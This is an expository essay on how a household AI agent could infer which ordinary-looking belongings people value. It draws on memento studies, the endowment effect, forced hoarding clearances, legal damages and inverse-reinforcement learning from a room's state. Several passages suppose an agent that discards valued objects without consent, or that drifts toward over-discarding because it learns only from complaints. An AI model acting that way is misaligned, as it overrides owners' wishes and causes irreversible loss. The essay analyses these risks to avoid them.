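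Owners are not always sure whether their own things have personal value. One person on the home tours had many cardboard boxes of what they called junk. They thought they should throw it all out but felt they ought to go through it first, which would take so long that they never began. We can't tell from this whether the boxes held anything of value to them.

### What people don't think to mention

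Most of this evidence depends on what people thought of when a researcher asked. People can value things they don't think of as special, and they may realise this only when they are about to lose them. The Chicago interviewers asked what it would mean to be without an object, but only about objects the person had already named.

Even then, people could misjudge themselves. One grandfather showed his interviewer a snapshot of himself and his two brothers from some fifty years earlier. He said he wasn't materialistic and wouldn't cry if the picture were suddenly destroyed, but talking about it had already brought him to tears. The photograph had turned up by accident and lain around the house until his wife put it on the television set. If someone had asked him about special objects a few months earlier, he might not have mentioned it.

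Petrelli and Whittaker (2010), in *Family memories in the home*, provide further evidence that people overlook things they value. The study covered 17 people from 13 families and 169 objects. The percentages for each kind of memento are the same as in 2008, and this is almost certainly the same fieldwork with one more family, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. But the paper also includes interviews about digital possessions. During the tours, only one person had chosen anything digital, a set of home-made cycling maps. When the researchers asked directly, people generally at first denied having any digital mementos except photographs. As they talked, they remembered videos of their children, saved emails and answering-machine messages. One person had kept a recording of their family singing "Happy Birthday". Another said that their digital things were special but that they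 had completely forgotten having them.

The interviewers' persistence may have led some people to exaggerate. But if people can forget a video of their own children, they can presumably also forget an everyday object such as a teaspoon.

A diary can catch some of these neglected objects. For *Things That Make Us Reminisce*, van Gennip, van den Hoven and Markopoulos studied fifteen adults in Australia, most of them staff or postgraduates at a Sydney university. Instead of asking for favourites, they had participants keep a paper diary for at least ten days and write down whatever they encountered that reminded them of their past. The diaries contained 208 usable entries. Physical objects prompted 52% of the memories, and these included tools, clothes, books and food, but rarely photographs. Earlier diary studies had found that objects prompted only about 17%, and the researchers suspected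 that their own instructions had steered people towards physical things.

However, the diaries record whether an object prompted memories, which is different from whether its owner valued it. One person ate supermarket porridge and remembered the porridge their father used to make. The memory was precious, but the packet was replaceable. Another person had many family photographs in the living room and would have been sorry to lose them, though none had prompted a memory during the study. The diaries also have gaps. One woman withheld hers because she felt it was too personal to share.

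### The range that the evidence allows

None of these studies measured how often personal value is invisible. To do that, someone would have to show a stranger the objects people value and count how many the stranger failed to pick out. The home tours come closest, because they divide mementos into kinds and we can estimate which kinds a stranger would recognise.

A very perceptive stranger who recognises all the photographs, artworks, memorabilia and idiosyncratic things as personally valuable misses only the everyday things, which are 28% of the total. A less perceptive stranger, who recognises photographs and art made by family and friends but takes the paintings for decoration and the memorabilia for clutter, misses 73%. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a stranger would miss between a quarter and three-quarters of the personally valuable objects, and more if the stranger is not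 allowed to open cupboards.

This range is rough. It relies on imagined strangers and doesn't measure how well real people read the signs around an object. The mementos come from 16 middle-class parents whom the researchers knew or reached through acquaintances. Petrelli and colleagues chose that group partly because the Chicago study had found middle-class people especially interested in memories and relationships. The Chicago sample was much larger and more varied, but it left out families whose three generations did not live near one another, and it is almost fifty years old. Both studies are Western. Still, even the lower figure means that more than one memento in four looks like any other household object, so cases like the father's mug are not rare.

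An agent holding a plain mug needs a different number, the chance that an ordinary-looking object is valued. That depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all objects in the home that somebody personally values. The share of valued objects that look ordinary is v, and the share of other objects that look ordinary is u. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an ordinary-looking object is valued is

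p = b·v / (b·v + (1 − b)·u)

Suppose a home contains 1,000 objects and its owner values 50 of them, so b is 5%. Half of those 50 look ordinary, and so do 900 of the other 950. Of the 925 ordinary-looking objects, 25 are valued, so p is about 2.7%. An agent that assumed a given ordinary-looking object was worthless would nearly always be right. But if it threw out 100 of these objects at random, it would lose two or three valued ones on average, and it would have about a 94% chance of losing at least one.

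These numbers are invented, and we know least about the base rate. The Chicago figure of five special things per person is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because people named only what came to mind. After the interviews, Csikszentmihalyi and Halton inventoried each family's living room and used the inventories to compare how much art upper-middle-class and lower-middle-class families owned. If they had also asked the families about each item, they would have had a base rate for at least one room.

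A study that measured invisibility directly would have to sample from all the objects in a home, not just the owner's favourites. Researchers could draw 200 objects at random from each of 100 homes, including the drawers and the loft, and photograph each one where it lay. Strangers would judge from the photographs how much the owner would mind losing each object. Each member of the household would separately say how much they would mind losing it and whether an identical replacement would do, which would separate sentimental value from usefulness. The rate of invisibility would be the share of personally valued objects that the strangers had judged unimportant. If 5% of the objects were personally valued, the study would have about 1,000 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly three percentage points, or somewhat more because objects from the same home tend to resemble each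 other.

If the researchers asked about every object, people would not have to remember each one, but they might still misjudge how they would feel about losing it, as the grandfather with the snapshot seems to have done. With the household's permission, the researchers could therefore box up some of the objects everyone had called unimportant, store them for a few months, and record which ones people asked to have back. This would miss attachments to things people take out once a year, such as Christmas decorations, unless the boxes stayed in storage for at least a year.

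## Which cues reveal personal value, and how well do people read them?

A cue is something observable, such as placement, wear or handling, that changes how likely it is that somebody values an object. A cue helps only if it is more common among valued objects than among the rest. If an owner displays half the things they value and half the things they don't, an agent learns nothing from seeing an object on display. Researchers have rarely measured both shares in real homes. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and single cases, which can show that a cue sometimes works or fails but not how often.

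### Display and placement

People who put an object where they will see it every day have usually preferred it to other things that could have gone there. On home tours run by Petrelli and colleagues, about three-quarters of the mementos people chose were outside cupboards and drawers. But many things nobody cares about are also in the open, so this figure alone isn't enough to judge how strongly display indicates personal value.

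*Dismantling Mantelpieces* (Hurdley, 2006), a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, is the closest study of display. Hurdley collected 145 questionnaires and interviewed people in 29 households about the shelf over their fireplace, or whatever display space they had instead. When she asked people to circle words that suited this space, 96 circled "focal point" and 52 "memory", but only 26 circled "precious". Eleven circled "storage", yet her tally of what was on the shelves has 47 entries for things in safekeeping or on their way to somewhere else. These included toenail clippers, bowls of screws and dirty mugs, so an agent that treated everything on a mantelpiece as precious would sometimes be wrong.

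Even objects that people had clearly put on display needed explaining. Belinda, a grandmother, had a heavy bronze of a man and a woman embracing. A visitor might have taken it for decoration. Her daughters had spent a lot of money on it, and one of them had pushed it home from town in a pushchair. Belinda was touched that her daughters thought of their parents as a couple like that.

Karen, a younger homeowner, had filled the wall above her mantelpiece with a framed length of Ikea fabric because a painting that size cost too much. She was pleased with it, so the fabric may have had some personal value, but she could presumably have bought another length. She also displayed an empty photograph frame while she waited to find the perfect picture for it, but by Hurdley's second visit it was in a bedroom drawer.

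Hurdley's own mantelpiece held two carved wooden faces, one on each side of a vase. One was a present from her young brother-in-law, which she found frightening and kept turned to the wall except when he visited. The other, the head of a Fijian man, was her most precious object. One of her grandfathers had carved it for her great-grandfather on the other side of the family. Her husband hated it, and she resented him for not realising how much it mattered.

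The position of the two faces would suggest that they were equally important. One is reversed, which is a further cue, but an agent could easily misread it. Hurdley disliked the carving but thought it would be "heresy" to get rid of a gift from her husband's brother.

Hurdley concluded that "vocal" objects, which matter because of the stories people tell about them, may not be the "focal" ones people choose for their looks. An empty space can matter too, as some people drew what she considered a bare mantelpiece and then circled "home", "family" and "precious".

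### Protective storage

People seldom go to the effort of wrapping something in tissue, or giving it its own box, if they don't mind losing it. The care the Chicago lawyer took in unpacking his trombone is a better cue than its place in the basement, since lofts and drawers are also full of dormant things.

However, people also store things carefully for reasons other than personal value, such as fragility. Bruce Hood, the psychologist behind the copying-machine experiment, has collected about sixty old horror-film posters. He explained in Hidden Brain's *Why We Hold On To Things* that he has hung as many as he can, but most are carefully folded away until he finds the courage to sell them. He realised that the thrill of bidding in online auctions had driven him more than the posters had. His reluctance to sell suggests some attachment, but an agent that found the folded posters couldn't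 tell whether they were keepsakes, an investment or left over from a past interest.

### Wear, damage and repair

Wear is evidence of use, and people grow more attached to some objects as they use them. Hood's daughter became attached to a blanket as a baby and still has it at 26, and many of his students have admitted to keeping something similar. A man also told him that during the wartime bombing of London, his mother went to shelter in the Underground without her blanket, and people had to stop her from going home to fetch it. A blanket that somebody has slept with for years will probably be thin and stained, so an agent that treated damage as a sign of rubbish might discard it first.

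But wear does not always indicate value. The most worn things in a house may well be the doormat and the washing-up brush, while some valued things show no wear at all, such as an heirloom brooch that its guardian had never really worn. Damage may also be unrelated to the owner's use of an object. Hurdley had a wooden pig from a former boyfriend, which her dog had chewed. It stood on the floor, and she "didn't like to throw it out, exactly". The tooth marks alone do not show that she valued the pig. If they are a cue, it is because she kept it afterwards.

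A repair should be stronger evidence of personal value when it costs more than a replacement. If the owner of the two mugs had glued a new handle onto one when the supermarket sold the same mug for a few pounds, thrift would be a poor explanation. This is inferred from costs, not measured, and it doesn't extend to boots or bicycles, which people mend because mending is cheaper. Some people also mend things because they hate waste, and others may leave a treasured object alone because a repair would remove marks they want to keep.

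### Inscriptions and dates

A name or a date can connect an object to a person or an occasion, and a camera can read it. Belinda's display shelf held a small ball of hard dough that her grandson had made from a kit, with his mother's help, when he was very young. It was marked with a G for Grandma, though Belinda couldn't make out the letter. She had put the ball there so that he would feel it was important, "which of course it is". About two years later, she had stopped noticing it and had forgotten it was still there.

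An agent that could make out the G and knew it stood for Grandma would be right to treat the dough as more than rubbish. It still wouldn't know how much Belinda would mind losing it, or whether her grandson, now five, would mind more than she would. Hurdley thought the dough had served its purpose once it had made the boy proud of what he had produced.

Many inscriptions have nothing to do with the owner. Factories print names on mugs by the thousand, and every till receipt has a date. The date on the Buenos Aires café receipt meant something only to people who knew about the trip. Belinda's bronze came with a pamphlet about its maker, but a reader would not learn about the pushchair from it.

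### Things that are broken or useless

When someone keeps an object that has no practical use and that nobody would buy, they are more likely to have a personal reason for keeping it. The broken mug on the home tours is one example. Similarly, Hood and his wife have kept her late parents' furniture, crockery and glass ornaments in their attic for 20 years. He described these things as rather useless by today's standards but said that their sentimental value was real.

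However, people may also keep useless things because they have never got round to deciding whether to throw them out. Kirk and Sellen, in *On human remains*, distinguish the things that families choose to keep from those they accumulate. The distinction matters to someone clearing a loft, but a chosen object and an accumulated one can look the same. Petrelli and Whittaker describe research showing that office workers build up large collections of paper "just in case" and put off deciding what to keep until they see whether they need it. Old household files may survive for the same reason.

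### Grouping with other mementos

People tend to keep the photographs they care about in albums, or in a box with other things from the same stage of life. An unremarkable key in a box of letters and baby shoes is therefore more likely to be a memento than the same key in a kitchen drawer.

Neither tidiness nor mess is a reliable sign of such a group. Petrelli and Whittaker quote the scholar Jennifer González, who held that both a careful arrangement of heirlooms and a jumbled, hidden heap of dusty objects can represent a person's past. Things can also end up next to mementos by accident. Hurdley's mantelpiece held her most precious object, her grandparents' wedding picture, reminders of vet appointments and a key for a friend coming round later.

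Sometimes an object belongs to a group whose other members are in other houses. On holiday in Egypt with her father, Hurdley bought a reproduction head of Nefertiti of a kind that every tourist shop seemed to sell. Her father bought one too, and she took two more home for her mother and brother. She wasn't sure she liked hers, but when she noticed it, she thought of the other three, and the four heads seemed to connect a family that divorce had scattered. An agent in her living room would see only a cheap souvenir, not its connection to the other three.

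### How people handle and speak of things

Petrelli and Whittaker recorded how people held or caressed objects while describing them, because they regarded this as a sign of emotion. A household agent could notice such handling over months, whereas a visiting researcher has an hour or two. But people also handle hot dishes and thin glass carefully, and they can be careless with things they love, like the grandfather's car keys that ended up under the mower.

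The owner's account is probably the most informative cue, since only the owner may know the object's history, but it depends on who is listening. Alison, another of Hurdley's interviewees, had several versions of the story behind a decorative plate. She might tell the long one to somebody she wanted to know better, and tell others only that she got it to remember her godmother. Some interviewees answered every question briefly, and Hurdley warned researchers against favouring good storytellers. An agent would make that mistake if it judged attachment by the length of an answer.

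Enthusiasm can be equally misleading. When Belinda's grandson gave her the dough ball, she told him how lovely it was while trying to find out what it was supposed to be. An agent listening in would have mistaken her words for delight, when she was mostly being kind.

### Strangers in other people's rooms

Nobody has tested how well people combine these cues to judge what an owner would hate to lose. The best-known experiment on judging people from their rooms, *A Room with a Cue* (Gosling, Ko and colleagues, 2002), tested judgements of personality. Observers looked around 94 offices and 83 bedrooms without meeting the occupants, and rated each occupant on five broad traits. The researchers correlated the observers' pooled ratings with ratings from the occupants and from people who knew them, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean that the rooms had not helped.

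| Trait | Offices | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Emotional stability | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | −0.04 | 0.20 |

Observers judged openness from bedrooms impressively well, although pooling several people's ratings cancels out some individual errors. They did no better than chance when judging agreeableness from offices.

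These figures don't apply to attachment. A personality trait affects many objects, so an observer who misreads one poster can still judge the person correctly from the books, the colours and the state of the desk. Attachment to a particular book has to be judged from that book and whatever surrounds it. Someone could correctly conclude from a varied bookcase that its owner is curious and open-minded, yet have no idea which paperback was a present from a dead friend. Knowing the owner's personality might still help a little if it indicated whether they tend to keep things.

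### Owners and everyone else

The endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more once they own it. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, tested whether non-owners anticipate this effect. They gave a university travel mug to about half of 61 Cornell students and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The other students named the most they would pay for one. Each group then guessed the other's average price.

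Owners wanted $5.40 on average for their mugs, and buyers would pay $1.56. Buyers guessed that owners would want $4.06, so they expected a gap but underestimated it by about a third. Students who had heard a lecture about an almost identical mug experiment guessed no better than the rest. In a second study, a $2 reward for an accurate guess made no significant difference.

In a third study, the error cost people money. Students acting as agents had $10 to buy a mug with a single offer, and they could keep the change if the owner accepted. Owners accepted only 19% of the offers. An offer of $6.50 would have succeeded 62% of the time and earned an average of $2.15, whereas the agents earned 75 cents. When deals fell through in a similar study, people more readily blamed the other side's greed than the effect of owning a mug. Giving agents a mug of their own helped. Those agents offered $6.24,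 compared with $5.36 from agents without one.

The owners had only just received these mugs, all of the same model, so the experiments test the effect of ownership without personal history. They also measure attachment by price, which is a crude proxy. The campus shop charged $5.95 for the mug, so owners may have been avoiding a bad deal as much as expressing fondness for it. Non-owners would probably underestimate the value of a father's mug by more, but the experiments can't establish that. The gap may also be easier to close than these results suggest. Dyke, Noble and colleagues claim in the title of *Empathy for the Partner Eliminates the Endowment Effect* that empathy removes the difference between owners' and buyers' prices.

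A household agent has no possessions, such as a mug, that it could imagine losing. It wouldn't need to imagine the loss if it had good data on how much outsiders underestimate an object's value to its owner, but owners would have to supply that data. A model trained on photographs of household objects that strangers had labelled important or unimportant could learn the strangers' underestimates too.

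### Friends, partners and children

Knowing somebody well ought to help people recognise what that person values, and gift-giving partly tests this. In *Sentimental value and gift giving* (2017), Julian Givi and Jeff Galak compared what givers choose with what recipients want. In one experiment, the choice was between a framed photograph of the recipient's favourite musician and a framed photograph of the giver and recipient, who were friends, having fun together. TIME's *Here's How to Give the Perfect Present* (2017) reports that 63% of givers chose the photograph of the friends for a birthday, while 79% of recipients wanted it, and that the figures for a going-away party were 76% and 96%.

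According to Medical Xpress (2017), the mismatch persisted even between close friends and romantic partners. The romantic partners chose between a gift card for a favourite shop and a photograph of the couple in a frame carved with their initials.

These givers may have judged correctly what the other person would treasure. Givi argues that they see a sentimental gift as risky and a gift that matches the recipient's tastes as safe. Consistent with this, people who had just written about a risk that succeeded were more likely to choose a sentimental gift than people who had written about one that failed. If he is right, people choose gifts as if sentimental value mattered less than they may suspect it does, and an agent that learned only from those choices would underrate it.

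Givers can also overestimate how much a recipient will value a sentimental gift. UT Arlington's *The science of gift-giving* (2024) describes a review of nearly 30 papers. Freling, who co-wrote the review, called sentimental gifts risky because recipients don't always value them as highly as givers hope. Recipients can prefer sentimental gifts on average even if some disappoint. Nearly all the research comes from the United States or Britain, and Givi told Science News, in *Here's how to give a good gift, according to science*, that cultural norms override his findings.

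Choosing a new present is also different from recognising what somebody already treasures, and the only evidence on the latter is individual cases. Hidden Brain recorded Ryan Stayton in Austin, Texas, as he moved his mother's belongings into a storage unit. Most of it, including about ten purses, was "just crap" to him. Then he picked up a videotape of a television show he had been on as a child, and said he didn't know why she was keeping it. A stranger who read the label might have guessed. He added that such things have sentimental value and are hard to get rid of, so he understood sentimental value in general but couldn't explain this tape. People may find it harder to see why an object is precious when it commemorates them.

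Hurdley's husband and Matilda's children also failed to recognise a treasure they lived with. Relatives can therefore share a house for years without learning which objects matter to each other. We can't infer from these cases how often this happens, because researchers and journalists have good reason to record such surprises.

### How much a missing cue is worth

The invented home with 1,000 objects, 50 of them valued, also shows what an agent could gain from a single cue. Suppose the owner displays 60% of the valued objects and 20% of the others.

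| | Valued | Not valued | Total | Share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On display | 30 | 190 | 220 | 13.6% |
| Not on display | 20 | 760 | 780 | 2.6% |

Display is a useful cue here because it is three times as common among valued objects as among the rest. The chance that the owner values an object rises from 5% to 13.6% if the agent sees it on display, and falls only to 2.6% if it is not on display. An agent that protected only displayed objects would leave 20 of the 50 valued ones unprotected, scattered among the 780 objects not on display, and would protect 190 objects that don't matter to the owner.

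More cues would help if they were independent. Suppose that 60% of valued objects and 20% of others show signs of careful keeping, whether or not they are on display. Then 616 objects would show neither cue, and only 8 of them (1.3%) would be valued. But cues often occur together, because someone who frames a receipt will usually hang it up as well. If every carefully kept valued object were already on display, the second cue wouldn't help identify any of the 20 valued objects that aren't on display.

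The absence of a cue is strong evidence only when nearly everything the owner values has that cue. With the other figures unchanged, the owner would have to display about 98.5% of the things they valued for the chance that they value an undisplayed object to fall to one in a thousand. On the home tours, only about three-quarters of valued things were in the open. So when an agent picks up a plain mug from the back of a cupboard, the lack of any visible sign is weak evidence that nobody would miss it.

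## What is lost when someone else throws a valued object away?

In the invented home with 1,000 objects, 780 are not on display, and the owner values 20 of those. Suppose, unrealistically, that the owner has no use for the other 760. An agent that threw out all 780 would discard 38 unwanted objects for every valued one. If losing a valued object is more than 38 times as bad as storing an unwanted one, the owner would be better off with an agent that threw out nothing. Any rule for when to act and when to ask therefore depends on how bad each error is.

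### Grief for lost possessions

In *Our possessions, our selves*, Ferraro, Escalas and Bettman (2010) tested whether people grieve more for things they regard as part of themselves, as the theory of the extended self predicts. They measured this "possession–self link" by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "This possession was part of who I am". They measured grief by asking whether people missed the object, yearned for it, or felt upset, sad or depressed about losing it. All the scales ran from 0 to 100.

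In one online survey, 137 adults recalled permanently losing a cherished possession. The objects included a towel, an umbrella and a diamond ring, lost through theft, fire or carelessness. In another survey, 361 adults thought of a cherished gift, from someone else or from themselves, and imagined losing it. In both surveys, people who felt a stronger link to the object reported more grief. Ten extra points on the link scale went with two to four extra points of grief. The published statistics imply that the link alone accounted for only 12% to 20% of the variation in grief.

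The second survey also asked how expensive the object was, and price had no significant relationship with the strength of the link. But people rated expensive things as somewhat more important to them, and importance predicted grief separately from the link. Multiplying the two coefficients suggests that an increase of one standard deviation in price went with only about 0.06 standard deviations more grief through importance. Price would therefore be a very poor guide for an agent trying to predict which losses would hurt.

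A better predictor of the link was whether the object represented something the owner based their self-esteem on. Someone who cares more about family than achievement may be distressed to lose a family photograph but not a sports trophy. Some people also felt linked to many of their possessions, whatever those represented.

These surveys can't show that the link causes grief, because the same people rated both in one sitting. They also covered only cherished possessions, and the first was limited to things that had helped to define their owners. We can learn from the results which cherished things people grieve for most, but not how much they would mind losing a typical memento. Ferraro and colleagues also didn't compare losing something by accident with having somebody else throw it away.

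### Burglaries, fires and forced clearances

Their paper also summarises older research on people who lost things suddenly. Burglary victims mourned their stolen possessions and told Maguire (1980) that their psychological losses were greater than their financial ones. Sayre and Horne (1996) found that wildfire victims who were replacing ordinary goods saw the shopping as a chance to redefine who they were.

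It is hard to tell how much of this distress came from losing the objects, because a burglar also invades the home and a wildfire may destroy it. People invite a household agent in, so a loss it causes could feel less like a violation or more like a betrayal.

Forced clearances are a closer comparison, because somebody enters a home and removes things they consider worthless, often meaning to help. These clearances happen to people with hoarding disorder, a persistent difficulty in parting with possessions that affects an estimated 2.5% of the population. For *Exploring experiences of forced clearances in people with hoarding difficulties*, Parker, Waddington and Gregory (2026) interviewed nine people in the UK whose homes or belongings had been forcibly cleared. No earlier study had asked such people about the experience.

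Seven of the nine people scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder on a questionnaire about the clearance, although losing belongings doesn't meet the formal criteria for that diagnosis. Two of the seven were describing clearances that relatives had carried out more than 30 years earlier. One of the two had lost their only reminder of someone who had died. This person compared the experience to their own death, said they no longer trusted their parents, and began to hoard even more.

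Another participant scored zero. A relative had cleared out their things six years earlier. The participant recognised that she meant well, but had been angry at the time and had driven around looking in bins for what she had taken. A participant who had lost a house to repossession had saved some belongings but still regretted having "picked up stupid things". Letting people choose what to keep may not protect them if they have to choose in a hurry.

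The interviews covered only nine people, recruited mainly through support groups, so they can't show how common such reactions are. Some of the nine had been through earlier traumas, some faced fines or eviction, and one said belongings were stolen during the clearance. They also lost many things at once and, by definition, found it unusually hard to part with anything, so we can't infer that somebody without the disorder would suffer for decades over losing one mug. But the interviews show that a well-meant clearance can do lasting harm.

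Clinical guidance strongly discourages clearing a home without the person's consent. According to the British Psychological Society's *A Psychological Perspective on Hoarding* (2024), forced clearances may improve the home for a while but are unlikely to change the person's behaviour, and they may be traumatic. It recommends drawing up rules with the person for sorting and discarding. It also advises psychologists to avoid persuasion, which can strengthen the belief that nothing needs to go. The International OCD Foundation's *Addressing Housing Issues* adds that people may acquire more things to cope with the distress, and that their homes eventually fill up again. *In an ideal world that would be a multiagency service* reports a similar observation from a housing staff member, who said that the same cases come back a couple of years later.

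Parker and colleagues accept that authorities may have to clear a home, but only as a last resort. British law lets them intervene over vermin or a threat of disease. Otherwise, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, including unwise ones. If professionals should hesitate to discard things in a dangerous home, a household agent has even less reason to clear an untidy kitchen shelf against the owner's wishes.

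### What a court would pay

Edwin and Virginia Mieske had 32 reels of home movies, beginning with their wedding and including relatives who had since died. They took the reels to a drugstore in Washington State to have them spliced together. The film disappeared overnight from a processing lab, apparently because a cleaning company threw it away. When the manager searched the dumpster, a truck had already emptied it.

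The companies that had handled the film argued that they owed the couple only the price of 32 blank rolls, which is like replacing the father's mug with another one from the supermarket. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld an award of $7,500. The court reasoned that an owner who can't buy or reproduce what they lost "simply cannot be made whole". Yet it also upheld an instruction that barred the jury from compensating any "unusual sentimental value". The judges took this to exclude only excessive or mawkish feeling, because they reasoned that a broader exclusion would prevent anyone from recovering damages for the wrongful death of a spouse or child.

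Other owners have received much less. Police in Anchorage seized Steven Landers' family photographs and videotapes during a drug investigation and later disposed of them without telling him. The trial judge told the jury to consider only market value, and the jury awarded Landers $1 for the photographs and $25 for five tapes. In *Landers v. Municipality of Anchorage* (1996), the Supreme Court of Alaska ordered a new trial based on the items' value to their owner. But the court defined this as his actual monetary loss, such as the cost of film and developing, and declined to include sentiment because it is difficult to measure.

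A minority of American courts include sentimental value in damages. An Indiana court did so for rings that a man had won in motor racing, but it counted only the feelings an item normally generates and warned against large awards for an owner's atypical attachment. A chipped mug normally generates no such feelings, so its owner might recover little even under this more generous rule. By contrast, in a case tried in 2008, a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion* awarded a former FBI linguist $5,005 for three family photographs that the government had failed to return.

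American law also distinguishes deliberate harm from carelessness. In May 2026, members of the American Law Institute approved a new Restatement, an influential summary of the law for judges, on remedies, according to the institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026). The law professor Merle Weiner, in *Reconsidering Negligent Infliction of Emotional Distress for Loss or Injury*, explains that a draft allowed damages for emotional distress after some intentional wrongs against property, if distress was especially likely. Owners generally can't recover such damages when the harm to their property was negligent, even if the property is a pet. If a court treated an agent's mistake as negligence, the owner of the father's mug would probably recover only the price of an ordinary mug.

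These awards are poor evidence of how much people lost, since the courts excluded sentiment, partly because they couldn't measure it. Porat and Ben-Shahar argue more broadly in *The Restoration Remedy in Private Law* that emotional distress is hard to verify and quantify, and that money is often ill suited to repairing it. Even a generous payment, for example, would not let the Mieskes watch their wedding again.

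### What keeping too much costs

An agent that never discarded anything would avoid all these losses, but it would be little help to someone who wants a tidy home. Extreme clutter is also dangerous and hard on families. *Psychosocial interventions for hoarding disorder* (2024) links hoarding to a higher risk of fire, greater damage when fires occur and a disproportionate number of deaths. Parker and colleagues cite research in which relatives of people with hoarding disorder carried a burden at least as heavy as that of relatives of people with dementia.

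Most homes are nothing like this, and the evidence on ordinary clutter is much weaker. *Can Encouraging Picture-Taking Increase Donations of Used Goods?* (Winterich, Reczek and Irwin, 2018) reports that the average American home contains at least 50 unused items. Those clothes, toys and gadgets could be a nuisance without blocking a doorway. In a survey by Life Storage, 62% of participants said keeping sentimental items didn't make them feel cluttered, and most had no more than a drawer or half a closet of them. The company rents out storage space, so it benefits when people keep things.

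Still, many people want to get rid of things but find it hard, like the participant on the home tours who could never face sorting through their boxes of "junk". Marketing researchers Winterich and colleagues thought that people keep some sentimental things because giving them away feels like losing part of their identity. If so, preserving the memory in another form should help. When participants could choose how to preserve it, 62% chose to take a photograph.

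Researchers used donation drives in student halls at Pennsylvania State University to test whether people donate more sentimental items when encouraged to photograph them first. Some signs only asked students to donate sentimental clutter, while others also suggested taking a photo. In the first drive, the suggestion increased donations by 35%. The second drive took place in six women's halls, three with each kind of sign. MinnPost's *Taking photos of your stuff might just help you declutter your house* (2017) gives the totals as 613 items with the suggestion and 533 without, a difference of 15%. In a separate study at a thrift store, donors who received a picture of the sentimental item they were giving away felt less strongly that they had lost a piece of themselves.

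The researchers concluded in The Conversation's *Cherishing stuff with a photo can help you let go of it* that people want only the memories, not the objects. This conflicts with Fletcher's view that people would refuse to swap a keepsake for a better reminder. The donation drives can't show which view is right. The totals included everything students gave, so some of the extra items may have had no sentimental value, and with only three halls on each side, the halls may have differed. The students also chose what to give, and presumably kept whatever a photograph couldn't replace. In *Scientists find clever way to help you de-clutter your home* (2017), Reczek herself suspected that the method might fail for something with a lot of sentimental value, such as a wedding dress.

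A photograph can therefore help an owner who is ready to part with something, but it doesn't entitle an agent to photograph the father's mug and then bin it. Talking can also help, and the British Psychological Society's guidance cites evidence that people who hoard can discard possessions at about the same rate as other people if they first spend time talking about those possessions. An agent that offered to take a photograph or listen to the owner's story might clear more of the shelf than one that decided alone, and the owner would be less likely to regret what was thrown away.

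### Comparing the two errors

If an agent keeps a mug that the owner doesn't want, the owner can throw it out later, but if the agent throws away a mug that the owner values, the owner can get it back only until somebody empties the bin. This is the best reason for treating the two errors differently, and it doesn't depend on any measurement of grief.

Keeping things also causes problems, though, and these probably grow faster than the number of objects. One box in a hallway is a nuisance, but ten may block the way out in a fire. An agent that always keeps the object across thousands of these decisions will eventually do real harm, even if each decision looked sensible. The asymmetry justifies caution about a particular mug, but not a policy of never throwing anything away.

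The size of the asymmetry is uncertain because none of these studies measured both errors in the same homes. Wrongful disposal may be the rarer error, since people probably treasure only a small share of what they own, but nobody knows the base rate. The evidence on how severe the loss is comes mostly from cherished possessions and forced clearances, and the evidence on clutter comes mostly from hoarding. An agent tidying an ordinary home would usually deal with milder cases of both.

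Whether a clear-out is worthwhile may depend on a few very bad losses. Suppose the harm to an owner is 1 unit for storing an unwanted object, 10 for losing a minor memento, and 1,000 for losing something like the father's mug. If every memento were minor, the average loss would be 10, well below the 38 at which the clear-out in the invented home stops being worthwhile. If one memento in twenty were like the father's mug, the average would rise to about 60, and the agent should leave everything where it is. The typical memento is the same in both cases, so asking people how much they would mind losing a typical one could badly mislead the agent.

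Complaints could also mislead the agent. An owner sees clutter every day and can tell the agent about it, but may not notice for years that something has gone from the loft. Parker and colleagues interviewed someone who had lost a storage unit and couldn't remember everything that had been in it. An agent that learned only from complaints would hear about most of the things it kept needlessly but few of those it wrongly threw away, and would gradually become too willing to discard things.

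## What can an agent infer from the way a home has been left?

An agent that learns only from complaints finds out about a loss after the object has gone. It could learn something earlier from the state of the home. People have usually lived there for years before a household agent arrives, and in that time they have put some things on shelves, stored others in the loft and thrown many away. The objects that remain, and where they are kept, therefore partly reflect what the residents wanted.

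Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this observation into a way to infer a reward function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning requires observing a person's actions, but their method needs only one look at a place where the person has been acting. Their concern was side effects rather than keepsakes. A robot might, for example, break a vase on its way to a door because nobody told it not to. People easily forget to give that instruction because the vase is already intact and they have no reason to think about it.

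### How the method works

In the main example, a woman called Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle. A robot then arrives, sees the intact vase and has to reach a purple door. It knows how the room works, including that walking into the vase breaks it. It also has a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether somebody is standing on a carpet, but it doesn't know how much Alice cares about each. Her reward function is a weighted sum,

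r(s) = θ · f(s)

where f(s) lists the values of the features in state s and θ lists their weights. The robot has to estimate θ.

It starts from a model of how Alice behaves, in which she mostly picks better actions. When two actions are about equally good, she chooses almost at random, and when one is much better, she nearly always takes it. More exactly, the probability that she takes an action grows exponentially with the total reward she can expect from it. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational.

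Suppose Alice can cross the room by walking straight ahead, which breaks a vase, or by going around it on the left or the right. Each detour reduces her reward by one unit. If she doesn't care about the vase, the straight route gets a weight of e⁰ = 1 and each detour a weight of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so she takes a detour about 42% of the time. If breaking the vase would reduce her reward by five units, the weight of the straight route drops to e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and she takes a detour about 99% of the time.

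The robot didn't see which way Alice went. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have produced the room it sees:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over every past that ends in s₀

Suppose a robot arrives and finds a vase intact in a room that Alice has crossed. If she crossed once, she must have detoured to the left or right of the vase, and she is 2.3 times as likely to do that if she cares about it as if she doesn't. If she crossed three times, eight combinations of detours could have left the vase intact, and she is about 13 times as likely to have taken one of them if she cares about it.

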